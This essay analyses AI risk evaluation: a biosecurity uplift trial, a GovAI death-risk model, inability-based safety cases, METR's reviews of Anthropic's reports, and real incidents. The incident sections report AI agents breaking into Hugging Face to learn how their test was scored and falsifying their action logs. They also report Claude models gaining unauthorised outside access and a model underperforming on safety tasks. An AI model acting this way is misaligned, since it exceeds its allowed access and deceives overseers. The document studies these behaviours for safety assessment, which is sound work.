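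*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) takes the opposite view of the older models, arguing from examples that models could already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon. Examples of good advice do not show whether a novice can follow it, which Active Site's trial did measure. But the trial's participants were ordinary volunteers, and a determined attacker might work harder and for longer.

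Participants' work was easier than a real plot in some ways, because they had an equipped laboratory, suitable materials and no need for secrecy. But they also could not ask anyone for help, study at home or continue after eight weeks, which made it harder. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

The trial also leaves out trained people. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed were more worried about sophisticated attackers than about novices. Company tests suggest that models speed up experts' research but sometimes confuse beginners. Righetti, also a senior author of the trial, wrote for METR (2026) that studies of expert teams would be much harder to run. Experts are harder to recruit, and success at new research is harder to define.

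We would learn more from repeating the trial with current models than from arguing further about the old ones, but in November 2026 Rodriguez and colleagues still described such studies as future work. The first trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. Righetti proposes running a trial every six months to check the quicker tests that companies run before each release.

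Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected little change, with a median forecast that the AI group would have a 7 per cent success rate if the study were repeated in 2026 and 11 per cent in 2030. The forecasters gave these figures before Rodriguez and colleagues showed how often the models had been wrong. Parry and colleagues also note that AI's scores on written tests have been rising faster than most forecasters expected.

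### How GovAI turns test results into deaths

Even a clear trial result would not show how many people an AI model puts at risk. Righetti's GovAI report tries to bridge that gap for one kind of attack, in which an individual or a group of up to five people releases a virus that kills more than 10,000. Aum was too large to count. The model multiplies six numbers:

expected yearly deaths = people with the education and money × share who could do the laboratory work × share who would get past other obstacles × share who try in a given year × chance that an attack becomes an epidemic × deaths if it does

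Righetti estimates the first four separately for three groups. In the table, an arrow shows how a number changes if AI passes two thresholds. In a trial, AI must raise the share of science graduates who can complete the laboratory work by ten percentage points. In a separate study, it must help them write attack plans that expert judges consider satisfactory.

| | Laboratory biologists with PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Everyone else |
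|---|---|---|---|
| People with the means | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could do the laboratory work | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would get past other obstacles | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

The report's tables label the third row the share who would be "caught or stopped", but the calculation uses it as a success rate. If the label were right, trained biologists would be the most likely to fail, which is the opposite of what Righetti argues.

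For the biologists, 150,000 × 0.20 × 0.67 gives about 20,000 capable people. If 0.3 per million of them try each year, there is one attempt about every 170 years. Including the other groups raises this to roughly one attempt a century. Righetti then assumes that 20 per cent of attacks become epidemics and that each epidemic kills about 2.5 million people.

| | Today | If AI passes both thresholds |
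|---|---|---|
| People able to make a known virus | 89,000 (23,000 to 405,000) | 981,000 (206,000 to 4.87 million) |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02 to 1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15 to 12.75%) |
| Yearly deaths | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |

The ranges are 90 per cent intervals, and the second column assumes that nobody adds new safeguards. If AI could also help find more dangerous viruses, the yearly figure would rise to about 52,000 deaths.

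The number of capable people rises 11-fold, but the chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that are less likely to try. Multiplying the central values in the first table attributes about 70 per cent of today's attempts to biologists with PhDs. With AI help, science and engineering graduates would account for more than 60 per cent of attempts.

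The death figures are medians from 100,000 simulations, although the report calls them "expected" deaths. When a few outcomes are far worse than the rest, the average is much higher than the median. If the results for today roughly follow a log-normal curve, a common shape for such data, the average would be about 8,000 to 9,000 deaths a year instead of 2,000. Cost-benefit analyses normally use the average.

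Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed Righetti's median estimates of 2,000 deaths a year today and 14,000 with AI help. The reviewers' combined medians were close to these, at 2,000 and 8,000. The experts alone had a higher median for today, at 5,000, but thought AI would add much less than Righetti did, raising it only to 7,000.

Individual reviewers also differed widely, even though the medians agreed. For several of the model's inputs, one reviewer's entire range lay above another's. The reviewers had read Righetti's draft and reasoning before answering, which probably drew their estimates towards the draft's. Their uncertainty grew at each stage, from about a factor of ten for the number of capable people to a factor of a thousand for deaths.

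The weakest input is the share of people who try. Righetti based it partly on about two cases in 30 years of a science graduate who might have pursued an epidemic virus, and partly on how often other rare crimes occur. If the public record misses most attempts, as ricin specialists believe, the figure may be far too low. Better trials would not improve this estimate, because they measure skill rather than how many people try.

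Active Site's trial is the closest test so far of the laboratory threshold. The AI group's success rate was 1.4 percentage points lower than the internet group's, with a standard 95 per cent interval for the difference of about −10 to +7 points. That interval excludes a ten-point gain, so the mid-2025 models probably did not reach the threshold. The match is loose because the trial used separate, partly simplified tasks over eight weeks, while Righetti's threshold involves a complete procedure over three months.

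### What developers have concluded

AI companies have become less willing to rule out the possibility that their models could help cause biological harm. In December 2025 OpenAI described GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm, according to the publication Transformer. Two months later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 with its third level of safeguards and judged the fourth unnecessary, but said it was unsure how test results translate into real uplift.

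Anthropic now uses two biology thresholds, a lower one for help with known chemical or biological weapons and a higher one for help with new ones. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the company treated the model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that the more capable Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, agreed with that judgement but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability beforehand.

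These decisions are consistent with the 2025 trial, because they concern newer models and because a company can apply safeguards before anyone has shown that they are necessary. Righetti recommends applying them early, since good safeguards take months to build and a trial may reveal the need for them too late.

### Why the lessons from cyberattacks don't carry over

Batalis contrasts the few biological attacks in history with the huge number of successful and failed cyberattacks. With so many cyberattacks, an analyst can hope to estimate how often attackers make mistakes and how that rate changes as models improve. There are fewer than two dozen biological cases, most of them from before modern AI, which is too few to estimate either.

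Feedback is also much slower in biology. The attacker who broke into British schools corrected faulty commands within minutes. In Active Site's trial, most people who could retry as often as they liked still ran out of time after eight weeks. Living material takes days to grow, and a failed experiment often doesn't show which step went wrong. Each mistake therefore takes longer to fix, which gives an impatient plotter more time to give up.

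Attackers benefit more slowly from advances in AI when an attack requires physical work. A better model can carry out more of a cyberattack by itself, but it still needs a person to do laboratory work. Robotic laboratories that take instructions over the internet could reduce that need, though according to Transformer, bioengineering still involves too many complicated steps to automate fully.

The greatest difference is how much harm a single success could do. The smallest epidemic in Righetti's model kills more than 10,000 people, over a thousand times as many as all biological terrorism killed from 1970 to 2019. A long run of failures is weak evidence against such an event. If the yearly chance of an epidemic had been 0.15 per cent throughout those 50 years, the chance of seeing none would have been 93 per cent. Even at 1.4 per cent, the top of Righetti's range for today, it would have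 been about 49 per cent.

If AI raised the yearly risk of an epidemic sevenfold, to 1.05 per cent, the next ten years would still have about a 90 per cent chance of passing without one. A decade without an epidemic would therefore be only weak evidence that the risk had not risen. Trials and better records of failed plots could reveal a change much sooner.

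## Safety claims that rest on what a model cannot yet do

Active Site's trial suggested that mid-2025 AI models could not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers. Developers use findings like this to make an *inability argument*, a case that a model is safe because it cannot cause the harm in question. The developer defines the harm, lists the abilities needed to cause it, tests the model for them and concludes that the model falls short.

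Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, contrast the inability argument with two arguments for models that could cause the harm. A control argument is that the developer's safeguards would prevent the harm, and a trustworthiness argument is that the model would not cause it even if it had the chance. Weak capability is one of the two sources of accidental safety, so an inability argument amounts to accidental safety that someone has measured.

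### A cyber example

Barrett and colleagues worked through a template for cyber misuse that Goemans and colleagues had published. Its main claim is that deploying the system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk", and two narrower claims support it:

- The system would not give attackers uplift in conventional cyberattacks in any realistic setting, even without safeguards.
- The system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks.

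A developer can test the claim about conventional attacks. One piece of evidence in the template is that the system scored no higher than a cybersecurity apprentice on a set of software vulnerability tasks. The words "even without safeguards" matter because a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it.

Nobody can write a test for an attack that nobody has thought of, so the template covers novel attacks with the developer's claim that it could detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. Because that response is a defence, even a textbook inability argument relies partly on something other than what the model cannot do.

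The seven-day claim depends on three others, including that the developer would notice the attack within a day and would shut the model down within a day of learning that it was no longer safe. Barrett and colleagues gave these three claims illustrative probabilities of 60, 90 and 80 per cent. If the claims are independent, the chance that all three hold is about 43 per cent.

When every part of an argument has to hold, small doubts about each part add up quickly. For an argument fragment with seven parts, Barrett and colleagues found that 95 per cent confidence in the conclusion required 99.3 per cent confidence in each part. A developer who was 95 per cent sure of each part could be only about 70 per cent sure of the whole. The parts could be less certain if the argument had several separate lines of support for the same claim.

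The monitoring claim also leads to a circular problem. The developer monitors for novel attacks because it can't predict them, but if the monitoring is unreliable, estimating how much harm the missed attacks could cause requires predicting those attacks.

Barrett and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small model, to simulate 50 experts estimating how likely various doubts about the template were to be justified. The estimated probability was 71 per cent for cyber risks outpacing the monitoring and 67 per cent for developers having reasons not to shut a model down. These figures deserve little weight because they came from a small model with no evidence about any particular company. The doubt about shutdown is still serious, because the safety claim depends on executives quickly switching off a product that earns money.

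The paper also includes a checklist of 19 ways in which a cyber inability argument can fail, in four groups.

| Group | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning | 4 | "Uplift" has a stricter meaning in the main claim than in the claims beneath it |
| Uncertainty about the future | 6 | A sophisticated attacker has AI tools that nobody has disclosed |
| Incomplete analysis | 3 | A weakness in someone else's software undermines the system's safety |
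| Bias | 6 | The developer picks an unusually hard test, so the model fails it |

None of the 19 questions covers how soon the results will be out of date, or whether the model lacked an ability or had it but made mistakes. A model that goes wrong at one step in ten may need only a retry to succeed, while one that cannot do a step at all may need new training.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

A developer who writes a safety case for its own model wants the case to succeed, so Barrett and colleagues recommend that outsiders look for flaws in it. METR has done this for several of Anthropic's reports on *misalignment*, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The possible attacker in those reports is therefore the model itself.

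Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 claims that the model could not undermine the company's assessment of its aims, partly because its reliability on complex tasks is limited. A model that tried to deceive its testers would probably make mistakes. This formal safety argument therefore relies partly on attacker error, and that support weakens as models become more reliable.

Anthropic's April 2026 *Alignment Risk Update* on Claude Mythos Preview looked at abilities a harmful model would need, including keeping secrets and acting carefully and decisively. Anthropic judged the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models" and wrote that it would have to speed up its work on mitigations to keep risks low.

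Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes eight main claims in its case on misalignment. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harmful things unnoticed. Others are that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe in most of the cases considered. As a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points out, the company raised its rating of the risk from "very low" to "low".

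On 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophe was low, but that it was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards and to the training meant to give the models good aims.

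They also criticised the evidence, calling the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The reason for a low estimate matters because capability changes quickly. The invented figures below give two models the same risk of catastrophe.

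| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it has harmful aims | 10% | 1% |
| Chance that it is capable enough to act on them | 1% | 50% |
| Chance that safeguards then fail | 50% | 10% |
| Risk of catastrophe | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Risk if it were certainly capable enough | 5% | 0.1% |

Greater capability could multiply Model A's risk by 100 but could at most double Model B's. METR's verdict suggests that Anthropic's models in July 2026 were more like Model A, though METR did not publish such figures.

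The review was fairly brief. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, though it redacted nothing. Its feedback led to minor changes, mostly of wording, and didn't alter the conclusions. Anthropic had already conceded part of the criticism in August, when it acknowledged as a limitation of its report that models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believed.

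Anthropic has since given METR much more access. According to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), six METR staff could use almost the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team from 15 October, and Anthropic has no veto over the risk analysis they publish. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that although METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Outsiders therefore have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

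In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was "very low but not negligible", partly because those models could not do very much. A year later, limited capability was still the main reason for METR's agreement, although the models had improved greatly.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, although nobody had told them to attack it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, learned in six days at OpenAI. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages, and about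 700 of them joined the attack.

Many of the agents had impossible tasks because of flaws that the test's designers had not noticed. They looked for ways to cheat, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, reports that they had a general way to cheat within four hours. But their written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained their answers. METR's understanding is that OpenAI had not included that check, so the cheat would have worked without the attack.

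The agents' most important known mistake therefore increased the harm. If they had known how the scoring worked, they would have had little reason to attack anyone. Correcting the mistake would have helped the victim, as it would have with JADEPUFFER's discarded key.

Several other things limited the damage. Many agents' runs ended at the same time early on 12 July, including those of every central coordinator METR had identified. METR does not know why, so this may have been luck. The remaining agents had found nothing useful about the scoring, and activity against Hugging Face fell sharply. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. OpenAI dates the last meaningful attack to the same day, which suggests that the cut-off stopped attacks that were still under way.

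In *When the "attacker" is an AI agent*, an article for the security company Sophos, McKerchar gives defences more of the credit, describing the attack as "loud" and saying that existing detections caught it. METR cannot settle how much the defences contributed, because its agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of safeguards. McKerchar also wrote that the agents were trying to get the test's answers. METR's account of their motive is more reliable, because it came a month later and drew on about 1,300 records of what the agents did and wrote.

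The agents' aims probably did much to limit the harm. They were seeking information about a test, and METR found no sign that they aimed to damage Hugging Face or its users. They recognised that the attack was outside their task and went ahead anyway, so restraint does not explain the outcome. Agents with the same access and a more destructive goal could have done much more harm, so the case offers little reassurance about future ones.

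It is also a poor basis for an inability argument, since the agents did get in. McKerchar suggests that they lacked stealth, which is hard to learn because no public collection of examples exists to train on and training doesn't reward a model for not getting caught. METR's findings make that less reassuring, because at least 20 per cent of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their actions, and about 7 per cent of the records contained small falsifications. In the cases METR saw, the deception was aimed at the scoring program rather than at people, but the same skill could be used on people.

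Anthropic's models have also attacked real systems during tests. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 acted outside the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In four other incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems after a configuration error connected a test to the internet.

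Anthropic's initial search of about 141,000 records did not cover one of those four incidents, which took place in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff found the missing records in August while preparing material for METR. Anthropic therefore did not know about the most relevant thing the model had done when it released Opus 4.6 in February. A wider search of about 481 million records found nothing else as serious.

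### Measured inability and unexamined failure

Others can check the claim "This model failed these tests, under these conditions, in July," and later results can overturn it. "AI attacks have not done much damage so far" is a much weaker claim because it leaves out why the attacks failed and when the failures might end. Both claims rely on weak capability, but a developer can learn what to watch only from the dated one.

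Even a claim based on testing can be weak if the test was small. If a model fails ten times out of ten, the upper limit on its success rate, at 95 per cent confidence, is still about 26 per cent. That limit may be good enough for a model that will make one attempt, but OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the test that led to the Hugging Face attack. If each of 20,000 agents independently had a one in 10,000 chance of causing a serious incident, the probability of at least one incident would be about 86 per cent. Ruling out a one in 10,000 rate at 95 per cent confidence would take about 30,000 test runs without an incident.

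Tests can also become too easy to show what a model cannot do. In June 2026, METR reported that it had run Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not set an upper limit on the model's capabilities (*Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). METR still thought the model was probably unable to automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because it sometimes misread subtle instructions and made poor choices about what to measure. That judgement is reasonable, but it rests on observed mistakes and expert opinion instead of a measured limit.

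Anthropic had faced the same problem in February, when it argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. Its tests no longer separated safe models from dangerous ones, so it based its finding about capability mainly on a survey of 16 staff. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

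### Expiry dates and safety margins

One remedy is to give each inability claim an expiry date. A trained model doesn't improve on its own, but people find better ways to use it and developers soon train a stronger one. If a model's measured ability is a certain factor below the dangerous level, and ability doubles at a steady rate, the time left is:

months left = doubling time in months × log₂(safety margin)

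METR's time horizons for software tasks have been doubling about every 3.6 months. The table applies that rate to three margins. Its last column assumes that the test understated ability by a factor of 3.4, which is how much GPT-5.3 Codex gained from a larger computing budget.

| Measured margin | Time left if the test is accurate | Time left if it understates ability 3.4-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.6 months | None |
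| 4 times | 7.2 months | Less than a month |
| 10 times | 12 months | 5.6 months |

The doubling rate for software tasks may not apply to secrecy or judgement, and progress can be sudden. Anthropic lists abrupt changes with scale among the limitations of its report, and OpenAI's models made a jump of this kind on AISI's hardest cyber range. A safety claim's expiry date is therefore best treated as the latest time to retest, since the claim could stop being true sooner.

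Anthropic's 2025 pilot report applied its conclusion to future models too, but only those within a stated scope. Such a limit works better than a date if progress is uneven, provided that the company checks whether each new model falls within the scope.

### Capability triggers

A *capability trigger* is a test result that obliges a developer to act, for example by adding safeguards or pausing a release. It has to be set well below the dangerous level of ability. If safeguards take six months to build and ability doubles every 3.6 months, the trigger should be set at about a third of the dangerous level. If the test also understates ability by a factor of 3.4, the trigger should be set at less than a tenth.

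Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research shows how narrow a margin can become. In August the company wrote publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version gave a central estimate just below two and included the statement that it "seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. Anthropic thought, however, that its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low.

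A gap of 1.5 per cent is meaningless when the estimate is that uncertain. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Crossing an early-warning threshold does not mean that disaster is close, but a developer that waits for proof of the crossing loses the time the warning was supposed to provide.

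Developers also choose their own triggers and can change them. Anthropic updated its thresholds for automated research and for new biological and chemical weapons in its August report. Early thresholds were partly guesses, so there can be good reasons to change them, but a trigger is more credible if the company has to justify any change before a model reaches it.

### Retesting

Companies have usually assessed a model when they release it to the public. METR's *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026) argued that regular assessments of a whole company were much more promising for addressing misalignment. The Hugging Face attack the following month supports this, because one of the main models involved was an internal one that OpenAI was still testing, so an assessment at public release would have come too late. OpenAI responded on 18 August by announcing that it would slow development while it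 overhauled its research and training systems, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026).

Outside reviews can also be slow. METR's November verdict on automated research arrived 113 days after the date it applied to, which is about as long as time horizons take to double. By then, it was more informative about the past than about the models Anthropic was using.

When a safety claim rests on safeguards instead of what a model cannot do, the safeguards need retesting too. According to the security blogger's summary, Anthropic revised its earlier rating of one biological and chemical risk to a less favourable one after discovering a gap in its filters that had gone unnoticed for 11 months.

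### When tests understate ability

All these remedies depend on tests that may miss what a model can do. A tester may give the model too little computing power or poor instructions. Testing one agent at a time can also miss what agents can do as a group. METR found that the agents in the Hugging Face attack together reached milestones that similar agents probably could not have reached alone. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. OpenAI's internal model was the main one in the attack, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every attempt at AISI's hardest range, also took part.

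A model might also hold back on purpose. A related worry is that models would scheme to get around the training used to bring out their abilities. Barrett and colleagues' simulated experts put the likelihood of this at 19 per cent, the lowest of eight doubts. The worry became harder to dismiss in November, when Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #194* that GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. If that can happen on a safety test, a low score may understate what the model can do.

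Testers can check whether a model is strategically underperforming. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes using another AI model to review GPT-5's reasoning, which helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be doing so. OpenAI also answered questions about how it had trained and monitored the model, which made METR more confident in the results. The first check depends on reasoning that people can read and trust, and the second depends on honest and complete answers from the company.

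Tests can also overstate a model's ability, as Naam's comparison of benchmarks with messy real work suggests. Developers then add safeguards too early, which costs money and slows useful work. But understating ability can leave a dangerous model without safeguards, so for severe harms a developer has good reason to assume that a model can do somewhat more than its tests have shown.
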